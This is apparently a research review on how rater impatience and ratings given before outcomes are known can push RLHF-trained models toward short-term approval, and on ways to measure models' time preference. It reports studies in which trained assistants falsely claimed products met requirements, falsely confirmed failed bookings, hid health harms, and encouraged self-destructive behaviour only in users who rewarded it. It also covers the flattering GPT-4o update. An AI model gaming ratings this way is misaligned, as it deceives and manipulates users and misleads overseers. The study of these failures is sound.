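Reinforcement learning can magnify what the reward model has learned, by an amount that depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk explain, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^((r_A − r_B)/λ), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. The same difference in scores therefore changes the odds more when the penalty is weaker. The table shows the effect of this step on the student's two responses, for an assistant that starts out equally likely to give either.

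| Rater's weight on later value | Leader in the reward model | Ratings for A | Assistant gives A (λ = 0.5) | Assistant gives A (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | B by 2 | 12% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | B by 0.75 | 32% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | A by 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 99% |

When the penalty is weak, training pushes the model towards whichever response most ratings favour. If 62 per cent of ratings favour A, the model almost always gives A. Under the milder bias, most ratings still favour B, so training removes the bias's effect.

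Even a mild bias could matter, because an assistant chooses among an enormous number of possible answers and the best of them may be nearly tied. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a bias that moves a tied pair from 50 to 53 per cent, which adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. With λ at 0.1, the assistant would then give the favoured answer 77 per cent of the time. If raters slightly but consistently prefer quick benefits, that preference could settle many near-ties in the same direction, and the user would notice it as a general habit of the assistant.

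### What the assistant would inherit

A rating of this kind can't separate present bias from impatience. One rater might halve the value of everything that isn't immediate. Another might discount exponentially at a steady rate that happens to halve the value of an exam some months away. Both would make the same choice between A and B, and the reward model would learn a present preference in both cases. As with money, researchers could distinguish the two only by using pairs whose benefits all lie in the future.

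Raters also differ from the people in the discounting experiments. The thirsty volunteers who took the earlier squirt of juice were going to drink it, but a rater gains nothing from the student's finished exercise and loses nothing if the student fails the exam. People may be more patient on a stranger's behalf than on their own, or they may hardly consider the stranger's exam at all. The example assumes that a rater's bias about their own rewards carries over to other people's, which needs separate evidence.

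A preference for A doesn't have to come from discounting either. A perfectly patient rater who can't foresee the exam would make the same mistake as a present-biased one. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and opinions can change afterwards. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight participants were asked to reconsider answers after using them. When they revised their trust, they mostly lowered it.

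If the bias passes through every stage, the immediate result is an assistant that favours its users' short-term benefit when helping them. This might not extend to the assistant's own choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, since the reward model may have learned only that finished solutions score well. Experiments are needed to measure how far training on one kind of answer changes another, because the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't predict it.

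### What the literature says about raters' biases

Raters' biases can reach models through their ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Sharma and colleagues, studying why assistants flatter their users, analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. This isn't evidence of present preference, even though flattery pleases now and may mislead later. A rater may choose the agreeable answer because they share the opinion or think it is correct.

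General accounts of RLHF list many other ways ratings can go wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists waning attention, time pressure and cognitive biases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes raters favoring long answers, favoring fluent but wrong ones, and letting their standards drift as they work.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that human biases probably affect raters' judgments and lists "myopia" as one candidate. The work it cites for this, *Metacognitive Myopia*, is about people's tendency to take the information in front of them at face value without asking how reliable it is. A rater with that tendency might believe a confident but false answer. In economics, "myopia" often means shortsightedness about the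 future, but the tendency described here has no particular connection with present preference, such as preferring a finished exercise to a lesson.

Shah and colleagues report no measurements of raters. To deal with bias in general, they propose avoiding situations where it is extreme and correcting for it with a model of how people err. They cite *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) for the ambitious version of this correction, in which a program learns the errors itself. That paper covers time preference and uses the familiar choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, but its hyperbolic discounters are simulated agents that can leave their path for a smaller, nearer reward.

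The argument closest to the student's example is in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that asking which response is better within a single session puts too much weight on smooth conversation and on making the user feel better immediately. Training then favours agreement and validation, even when these work against the user's longer-term interests. This mechanism is plausible, but the position paper does not measure how raters weigh the present against the future. Much of what it describes could happen even with raters who care a great deal about the future but can't foresee a response's later effects from a single session.

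### Inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same person gave different scores to the same or very similar material. They used PRISM and PluriHarms, two public collections of human ratings from 0 to 100. The median rater in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56 per cent of similar pairs. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems that differed only in wording.

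In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, these errors were systematic, so they shifted the average scores instead of mostly adding noise. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Raters' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

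The result shows that errors in ratings can persist instead of cancelling out, as they must if present-biased raters are to produce a biased model. It doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

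The test of "temporal consistency" measures whether a person gives the same item the same score on different days. It does not measure time preference, such as whether a person reverses a choice as a reward draws near. A rater who always values later rewards at half the value of immediate ones would get a top score, so filtering out inconsistent raters could increase the proportion who are consistently present-biased.

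### Shared shifts in judgment

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under strain, for instance after hours of reading about violence or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that validate the user's feelings at once, mirror the user's mood and put off suggesting practical help. This would resemble present preference because it favors comfort now over help later, but the proposed cause is distress rather than discounting.

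Their framework makes five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing material. Only developers and their contractors hold the records needed to test this, such as who rated what, when, and after how much distressing material. The other predictions concern the finished models. To test them, an outsider would give a model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each. Software would then count the sentences that validate the user and those that redirect the user towards help, and record how early the validation comes. The effect should be concentrated in the prompts about distress if strain among raters is responsible, but appear across all the prompts if developers have merely trained for a friendlier tone.

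The proposed trial run uses three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model. The first was saved after training on example answers, the second after training on preferences, and the third after training on tasks with checkable solutions. The preference ratings for Tulu's newly generated comparisons came from GPT-4o, not from people, so any change between the first two versions could come from a style passing from one model to another without a human rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis with a plan to test it, and they have no data from raters.

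The plan would probably miss ordinary present bias. Its measures of the rating records detect change, such as drift during a session or many raters shifting together after an event. A bias that raters had from the first day and kept throughout would not show up in those measures. If a present preference affected every topic equally, the comparison between distressing and neutral prompts would also support the friendlier-tone explanation instead.

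### The missing measurement

None of these works measured raters' time preference, and no published study seems to have done so for people who rate language models' answers. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which considers people comparing short stretches of an agent's behaviour, notes that the field has no rigorous treatment of discounting in this setting. It speculates that a program inferring rewards from such comparisons should use the same discounting as the people who made them, and that these people may well discount hyperbolically.

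The first half of the missing study, measuring raters' discounting, would be easy, because online workers can evidently answer the questions it requires. *Are You Sure* gave 370 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 18 questions from a standard test of discounting. One question offers a choice between $34 today and $35 in 186 days, and someone who finds the two equally good has a discount rate, k, of about 0.00016 per day. However, nobody asked these workers to rate a model's responses.

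A researcher could give raters the same test and then have them compare responses like A and B, matched for length, accuracy and tone. If the steeper discounters chose A more often, that would link their time preference to their ratings. To detect present bias specifically, the study would also need money choices and responses whose benefits all come in the future. Asking some raters to judge for themselves and others to judge for a stranger would show whether the bias carries over to judgments made for other people. A cheaper experiment would be to bias the labels deliberately. This could show how training handles a known bias, but not whether real raters have one.

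## Ratings given before the consequences are known

Even raters with no time preference could train a model to favour the present, because they judge an answer before its later effects appear. In the statistics exercise example, a perfectly patient rater who doesn't know about the exam compares 6 with 3 and picks the finished solution 95 per cent of the time.

A developer couldn't distinguish this rater from an impatient one using the ratings alone, but the two require different remedies. A patient rater will switch to the explanation after learning about the exam. An impatient rater who already knows about the exam and counts it at half its value won't switch, so the developer has to correct the ratings statistically or find other raters.

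### When ignorance favours the present

Not knowing an answer's later effects doesn't always bias raters toward the present. If they guess at those effects and guess too high about as often as too low, their errors affect the ratings much as carelessness would and don't reverse the ranking.

However, raters may leave out consequences they can't yet see, and then their ratings reflect only an answer's immediate value. This matters when the best answer for now differs from the best answer for later, but it does little harm when they are the same, as with a correct recipe.

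The assistant's answer can also influence the rater's guess about the consequences. If a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a television has every feature they want, the customer expects to be happy with it and rates the conversation highly, whatever the television is like. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for raising expectations.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put this problem into mathematical form. They add up the rewards r that a user receives at each step after the conversation, discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

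U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Someone who rates the conversation as it ends can only report the U they expect, which the assistant's answer has influenced. Liang and colleagues call this expected U the *foresight value*. The *hindsight value* is the expected U according to a separate forecast that doesn't depend on what the assistant wrote. The assistant can raise the hindsight value only by leading the user to better decisions, so making the future look good can raise only the foresight value.

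The factor γ appears in both values. A perfect forecast would therefore remove the rater's ignorance and leave their impatience as it was.

### Hindsight simulation

In *hindsight simulation*, the rater sees a simulated outcome before judging. Liang and colleagues tested it mainly with an assistant for an online shop. The assistant had the full details of three products, such as televisions. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features.

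The customer questioned the assistant and then bought one of the products or nothing. The rater judged the conversation at that point under the usual procedure, but under hindsight simulation first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. In both cases the rater compared two conversations from different shops and picked the more satisfactory one. Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, played the customer and the rater and simulated the outcomes. The researchers used 10,000 of these comparisons to train smaller models as shop assistants.

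Each purchase received a "true utility" score. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1.

After reinforcement learning on immediate ratings, an assistant based on Llama-2-7B received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. In one conversation, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered average satisfaction to 0.41 but raised average utility to 0.18.

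The comparison separates the effect of ignorance from that of discounting quite cleanly. The same model, with whatever time preference it has, acted as rater in both conditions and only its information changed, so impatience alone can't explain the difference.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people try two assistants based on Llama-3-8B, one trained on each kind of rating. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

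| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen almost no difference, with a slight lead for the worse assistant.

These people tested the finished assistants but didn't supply the ratings used in training. In a separate check, the simulated rater agreed with the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and its purchases matched people's 95 per cent of the time. The agreement is good, but the task was simple. The participants also weren't shopping for themselves, and the typical session lasted about five minutes.

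A bigger reservation is that the outcome wasn't really in the future. The television already lacked 8K resolution when the customer asked about it, so a rater with the specifications could have caught the false claim. By contrast, no rater can look up the result of an exam that the student hasn't taken. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that hidden facts distort ratings, but weaker evidence about consequences that haven't happened yet.

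### Where simulated outcomes mislead

The forecasts don't have to be very accurate to help. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training as the assistant, utility after reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They say this is because the assistant gains nothing from forecasting errors it can't influence. This protection disappears if the simulator is given the conversation and treats the assistant's claims as true.

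A simulator's errors may teach the assistant the wrong thing even when the assistant can't influence them. If a simulator predicts that every student will work through the last steps of an exercise, the assistant will be rewarded for leaving those steps to students who never do them. Language models may make this error, since Liu and colleagues found that they predict more rational choices than people actually make.

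A simulated outcome can also hide a better alternative. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant had been trained with hindsight but mentioned only the $950 model, which the customer bought. Its racks were adjustable, so the outcome gave the customer no reason to complain. The researchers also trained assistants with "oracle hindsight", which gives the rater the full information. This is possible in a simulated shop with three products but hardly possible for career advice.

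The simulation must also run far enough ahead. According to the paper's analysis, if it stops N steps after the conversation, the share of the possible value that it can miss is at most

γᴺ⁺¹

Suppose the simulation covers 30 days in daily steps. It can miss about 4 per cent of the value for a user who discounts by 10 per cent a day, and 73 per cent for one who discounts by 1 per cent a day. Patient users therefore need the longest forecasts, which are usually the least reliable. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for long processes with several stages.

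### Training on users' approval

Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for free, so developers have a practical reason to use these immediate reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model learns from such feedback. They list four reasons why it can be flawed. One is "myopia", meaning that users may approve of an answer before its bad effects appear. Users may also like being agreed with, not know what the model has done, or deliberately try to encourage harmful behaviour.

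The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, they collected the model's conversations with simulated users, used the users' reactions to label the best and worst conversations, and trained the model on those labels. The next round used the updated model.

In one scenario, a user asked the model to book travel, and the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. The simulated users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether the user really wanted to make the trip. A real traveller would give the thumbs-up before discovering that the confirmation was false.

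In another scenario, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they tried it, they had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings in the rest of the conversation. The model learned not to mention the negative consequences. Users gave these ratings after the pleasant experience but before the harm, which for smoking comes much later. Collecting ratings after some of the consequences can be worse than collecting them before any, if the good ones come first. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

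The model also learned to treat users differently. In conversations resembling therapy, only some of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging self-destructive behaviour. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from what they wrote about themselves and encouraged such behaviour almost only in them. Someone checking average satisfaction or a few typical conversations could easily miss this.

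After a second model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the trained model stopped giving false booking confirmations but steered users away from booking instead.

The experiments used simulated users, so they can't show how often real people reward such behaviour. They do show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit the users who reward it, even if there are only a few. They don't isolate the effect of myopia, because the users also liked agreement, which would have produced some of the same results without any delayed harm.

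### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

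The longer account adds that the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Neither account reports a comparison in which only the thumbs signal changed, so how much that signal contributed is uncertain.

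OpenAI's checks before release had a similar weakness to the new signal. A small trial suggested that users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a release, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions. Two days after the full release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The trial may have been too short, or had too few users, to expose the problem.

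OpenAI said in its first explanation that it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It didn't explain how it would measure this.

### Approval and later regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, compares users' ratings with signs of harm in real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential". In one example, a user repeatedly asks Claude what to text a romantic partner and sends its wording unchanged.

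A language model classified the conversations. In a sample of 1.5 million from December 2025, severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The researchers studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. But the rate was well below average when the text contained signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't theirs. Some of these users had sent messages that the assistant drafted for them and later wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition".

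The study compares different conversations, and nobody rated the same one twice, so it can't show that people approved first and regretted it later. The classifier also used expressions of regret to decide whether someone had acted against their values, so low ratings in that group are almost guaranteed. The participants who tested the shop assistants provide better evidence of a change of mind, though only about fictional purchases.

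The result for false beliefs is more troubling. Users who appeared to have adopted one still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, and most showed continued belief instead of regret. Asking them again in six months might produce the same rating, because a delayed rating helps only if the user has recognised the harm by then.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model gives higher scores to disempowering answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best from larger and larger sets. Picking from larger sets barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The model that graded the answers was inconsistent, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that a reward model that developers have also trained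 for other aims may not fully reproduce a pattern in users' raw ratings.

### Waiting for real outcomes

The alternative to simulation, asking the student again after the exam, is slow. In a procedure like the one Williams and colleagues used, each round of training needs ratings of the latest model's answers. If the developer waited three months for each round's ratings, five rounds would take more than a year, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

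The ratings would also be harder to interpret. An exam mark depends on the teacher, how well the student slept and their other work, so a developer would need many more cases to detect the effect of one answer. Many users would never reply. As Sharma and colleagues point out, someone who regrets following advice may not return to the assistant to mention it.

Learning from real outcomes also raises an ethical problem, because a developer can find out that an answer is harmful only by letting it harm someone. Liang and colleagues chose simulation partly for this reason, and Williams and colleagues cite cost and ethics as reasons for not using real users.

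Delay also gives a model more time to influence the person who will rate it. An assistant rewarded for a user's satisfaction six months later might do well by making that user dependent on it. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long periods improves. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce a significant increase in harm.

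A rating given after the exam may still show present bias. The rater then knows the outcome, but the exam is recent and the evening that the finished solution saved is long past, so the rater may undervalue that evening rather than the exam result.

### Whether the model prefers earlier rewards

In all these cases, immediate approval had, or could have had, too much influence on training. This doesn't show that the resulting models prefer earlier rewards, because none of the experiments gave a model a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The customer with the wrong television didn't get a smaller benefit sooner, but only believed for a few minutes that they had found the right one.

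The false claim about the television doesn't show that the assistant is impatient either. Its only reward in training depended on how satisfied the customer was at the end of the conversation, so a perfectly patient agent would have behaved the same way. The behaviour is therefore compatible with any discount rate. An assistant trained to please might even recommend waiting for the $110 if the user seemed proud of being thrifty.

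Training on immediate ratings could still affect a model's time preference indirectly, because habits learned in one task sometimes spread to others. Liang and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B shop assistant only on shopping, but also ran it through a set of tests for made-up information. It averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings. But the training and the tests both concerned truthfulness, so they were much more closely related than flattery and discounting are. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, models that had become harmful often scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

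The two shop assistants would make a good test because they started as the same model and their training differed in whether the rater knew the outcome. A researcher could offer both the same choices between earlier and later payments. If the assistant trained on immediate ratings took the earlier payment more often, that would be evidence that the timing of ratings can change a model's own time preference. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

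## How a model's time preference is measured

To compare the two shop assistants, a researcher would need a set of choices and a way to score them. Psychologists have long measured impatience with a fixed questionnaire or a search for the indifference point. Detecting present bias takes a further test that offers the same pair of rewards twice, once with the sooner reward available immediately and once with the same delay added to both. These methods need only questions and answers, so they suit models whose internals are secret, though some researchers also look for time preference in a model's activations.

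### The Monetary Choice Questionnaire

The 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire comes from *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (Kirby, Petry and Bickel, 1999), which compared 56 heroin users with 60 people of similar age who didn't use drugs. Each item offers a smaller sum today or a larger one after a delay of one week to six months. In *Discounting of delayed rewards* (2023), Yeh, Tegge and colleagues describe the questionnaire as widely used and extensively validated, but that validation was done with people.

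Every item has a discount rate at which its two options are equally good:

k = (later sum / sooner sum − 1) / delay in days

Someone with a discount rate k of 0.006 values $55 today and $75 in 61 days equally. People with a lower k wait for the $75, and people with a higher k take the $55. The items cover nine rates from 0.00016 to 0.25, with a small, a medium and a large later sum at each. One item at the highest rate offers $31 today or $85 in a week, and only a very impatient person takes the $31.

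To score the answers, a researcher tries values of k between the nine rates and keeps the one that predicts the most of the 27 answers. beezdiscounting's *Scoring the 27-Item Monetary Choice Questionnaire*, a guide to a free scoring program, gives the example of a respondent who took the immediate sum on every item up to a rate of 0.016, on two of the three items at 0.041, and on none above that. The best k is 0.065, which predicts 26 of the 27 answers.

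A respondent's consistency is the share of their answers that the best k predicts, and a low share suggests carelessness. This check is weak for models. A model that answered "later" all 27 times, regardless of the amounts, would have perfect consistency and the lowest possible k. The highest and lowest values of k also predict opposite answers to every item, so one of them always matches at least half the answers, and consistency cannot fall below that.

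### What k shows

The table shows the value today of a delayed $100 at two discount rates. The higher rate is the average for the people without a drug habit in the 1999 study. Claude and Gemini scored the lower rate on the questionnaire in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026).

| Delay of the $100 | k = 0.013 | k = 0.0016 |
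|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $72 | $95 |
| 100 days | $43 | $86 |
| 1 year | $17 | $63 |

The delay that halves a reward's value is 1/k, which is 77 days when k is 0.013 and 625 days when k is 0.0016.

A high k shows impatience, but it is not evidence of present bias. A chooser who discounts exponentially at 1 per cent a day values $75 in 61 days at about $41, so it takes $55 today instead, and its k comes out above 0.006. Its choices never reverse. A chooser with a β of 0.9 and no other discounting waits for the $75, so it scores as more patient than most people. But it takes $47 today over $50 in 160 days, which it values at only $45. With both payments a year further off, it prefers the $50, then switches to the $47 when the year is up. Only this second chooser has a present bias, even though its k is lower. The questionnaire can't detect this bias because all 27 of its sooner payments are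 due today.

### Titration and curve fitting

Titration searches for the indifference point directly. If the later reward is $100 in 100 days, the experimenter first offers $50 today. If the chooser takes it, the next offer is $25, and if not, it is $75. Each later step is half the size of the one before. Someone with a k of 0.013 would take $50, refuse $25 and $37.50, and take $43.75, with the offers converging on about $43.

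The experimenter repeats the search at several delays, which in studies of people can run from a week to 25 years, and then fits the hyperbolic and exponential formulas to the indifference points. The better fit indicates the shape of the discounting. Bickel, Odum and Madden (1999), in *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking*, found that the hyperbola fitted people's choices better in 74 of 89 comparisons. The delays have to be long enough to tell the two curves apart. If both curves pass through $43 at 100 days, the exponential gives $78 at 30 days and the hyperbola gives $72. At one year they give $5 and $17, a difference that is much easier to detect.

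Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran titration on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They kept the questionnaire's sooner sums and delays but changed the later sum until the model's answer flipped or the later sum reached 20 times the sooner one. The model's k was 0.0025 on the questionnaire, while the median from titration was 0.018, about seven times as high.

Titration's estimate of k can't be taken as the true value. When the model reasoned before answering, it had a flip point on only 10 of the 27 items, and it chose $31 today even over $620 in a week. Because items without a flip point yield no k, the model's mean k fell from 0.076 to 0.043 even as it refused delayed payments more often. The mean alone would wrongly suggest that the model had become more patient.

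Titration also assumes that a chooser who waits for one sum will wait for every larger sum. If that is false, the search finds only one of several flip points. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption. It estimated how the chance of waiting varied with the delay and the premium. In most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, the chance didn't rise with the premium and fall with the delay as expected.

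A safer procedure is to ask about every amount on a fixed grid. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* does this with multiples of the immediate sum and averages the results on a logarithmic scale. If the grid runs from 1 to 4 times the immediate sum and the model takes the immediate sum over half of that scale, the estimated indifference point is 2 times the sum. This average can be computed even when the model switches back and forth as the delayed amount rises, but a model that answers at random also gets an estimate of about 2. Reports therefore need to show the choices across the grid alongside the average.

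### The reversal test

The reversal test checks whether a chooser takes the sooner reward when it is immediate but waits for the later one when both are delayed. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* describes such a task for young people, in which the sooner reward came either immediately or in two weeks.

Some choosers switch the other way, and counting these switches gives a measure of noise. A model that chose each answer at random with equal odds would show the present-biased switch in a quarter of pairs and the opposite switch in another quarter. Present-biased switches are therefore evidence of a bias only to the extent that they outnumber opposite switches.

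Repeating the test with different later sums also gives an estimate of β. Suppose the model follows the quasi-hyperbolic formula and the rewards are g days apart. The smallest later sum it accepts in place of $100 is 100/(βδᵍ) if the $100 is due today, and 100/δᵍ if both payments are in the future. Dividing the second amount by the first gives β. If a model requires at least $125 when the $100 is immediate, but only $110 when both payments are a month further away, its β is 110/125, or 0.88.

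Testing for present bias requires asking the same questions with the earlier payment due today and again with it due later. Some published tests include only one of these versions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* has eight questions, all with the earlier payment a week away, so they can't show present bias on their own.

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran both halves on 20 models as one of 30 tests of bias. GPT-4o supplied the details for 200 management scenarios, and five tests per scenario made 1,000 tests of hyperbolic discounting. In each one, the model chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one in two separate conversations. The smaller reward was immediate in the first and distant in the second. The model answered on a seven-point scale, and most of the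 study's tests turn the two answers, a₁ and a₂, into a score like this:

score = ± (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

The score's sign depends on the order of the options. A positive score means the model was more inclined to wait when both rewards were distant.

| Score | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | Phi-3.5 |
| 0.35 to 0.42 | Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemma 2 9B |
| 0.22 to 0.29 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, WizardLM-2 7B, Claude 3 Haiku, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, Mistral Large |
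| 0.11 to 0.18 | Gemma 2 27B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 3B, Yi-Large, Llama 3.1 8B |
| 0.00 to 0.03 | GPT-4o mini, WizardLM-2 8x22B, Llama 3.2 1B |

The average was 0.24, and a program that answered at random scored about 0. The models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are of historical interest, but the scoring is worth studying for anyone repeating the test.

A model can get a positive score without reversing its choice. By the formula above, a move from 1 to 2 on the scale scores 0.5 and a move from 6 to 7 scores 0.14, though both are a single step and neither crosses the middle. An average of 0.24 therefore doesn't show how often a model changed its choice. Phi-3.5 probably did reverse its choices, since a single test scores 0.8 or more only if the answer moves from 1 to at least 5. A score near zero can come from either steady or random choices. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.00, but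 it also failed to pick any option in a third of the study's tests, so its score is weak evidence of consistency.

### What can distort the answers

An option's position in the question can affect a model's choice more than what the option offers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. It chose the larger sum 94 per cent of the time when that option came second and 17 per cent when it came first. The overall figure of 55 per cent reflects this order effect rather than a mild preference for waiting. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order in a random half of their tests, which keeps position from biasing the average but doesn't show how much it affects the answers. Asking every question in both orders and reporting the two results separately does show this, though it takes twice as many queries.

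A model's recall of published questions is harder to rule out. The beezdiscounting guide prints items from the questionnaire next to their k values on an open web page, and papers have quoted others for decades. Researchers can address this by writing new items with the same k values, using the formula later sum = sooner sum × (1 + kD), where D is the delay in days. At a k of 0.006, for example, $63 today matches $97 in 90 days, a pair that is unlikely to appear in any paper. If the old and new items give different scores, the scores on the old items may reflect recall.

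Most questions also leave out information that a sensible chooser would want, such as the interest rate. A model may assume one, and if it assumes that savings earn 5 per cent, it should choose $100 now over $103 in a year, however patient it is. *EconEvals* (2025) handles this with two separate tests. In the first, the model chooses between $100 now and a larger sum later, with no rate given. If its choices are consistent enough, they imply a yearly rate. In the second, the prompt gives a rate between 1 and 20 per cent that the model must apply, and the later sums are close to the point where the right answer changes. The second test measures arithmetic rather than preference because the model must use the stated rate, but if a model fails it, its results on the first test are unreliable.

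Doubt about payment has the same effect as a missing interest rate. Researchers can state in the prompt that both payments are certain, but the model's choice won't necessarily reflect this. Qwen3-4B noted in its reasoning that both sums were guaranteed, but still chose $31 today over $85 in a week, citing inflation. People in the 1999 study had a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they chose, whereas a model receives nothing, however the prompt is worded.

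When the prompt gives a model a persona, the test evidently measures what the model associates with that kind of person. The default prompt that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used with the Qwen models describes a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances, so even the default scores reflect the model's picture of such a person. A second prompt described a heroin user in treatment. With this persona and time to reason, the larger Qwen3-8B chose the later payment on 22 of 27 items, often citing recovery and self-control, whereas real heroin users had discounted about twice as steeply as other people. On one item, the model turned down an immediate $54 for a payment 117 days later.

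Researchers can ask a model to predict what people would choose, to advise a user, or to make its own choice. The eight-question list includes the question "Which option would you prefer?", while *EconEvals* has the model choose on a user's behalf. Results from such different questions should not be combined in one ranking of patience. For an assistant that gives financial advice, the recommendation matters more because it affects users, while for an agent that plans its own work, the model's own choice matters more.

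Finally, a model's answer can contradict its reasoning. Qwen3-4B, playing the heroin user, argued for taking $14 today and then answered "later". In another item, it gave nearly the same argument for taking $47 today whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but it answered "now" for $924 and "later" for $925. Researchers should score the final answers, but they have reason to distrust those answers if contradictions are frequent.

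### A test with a deadline

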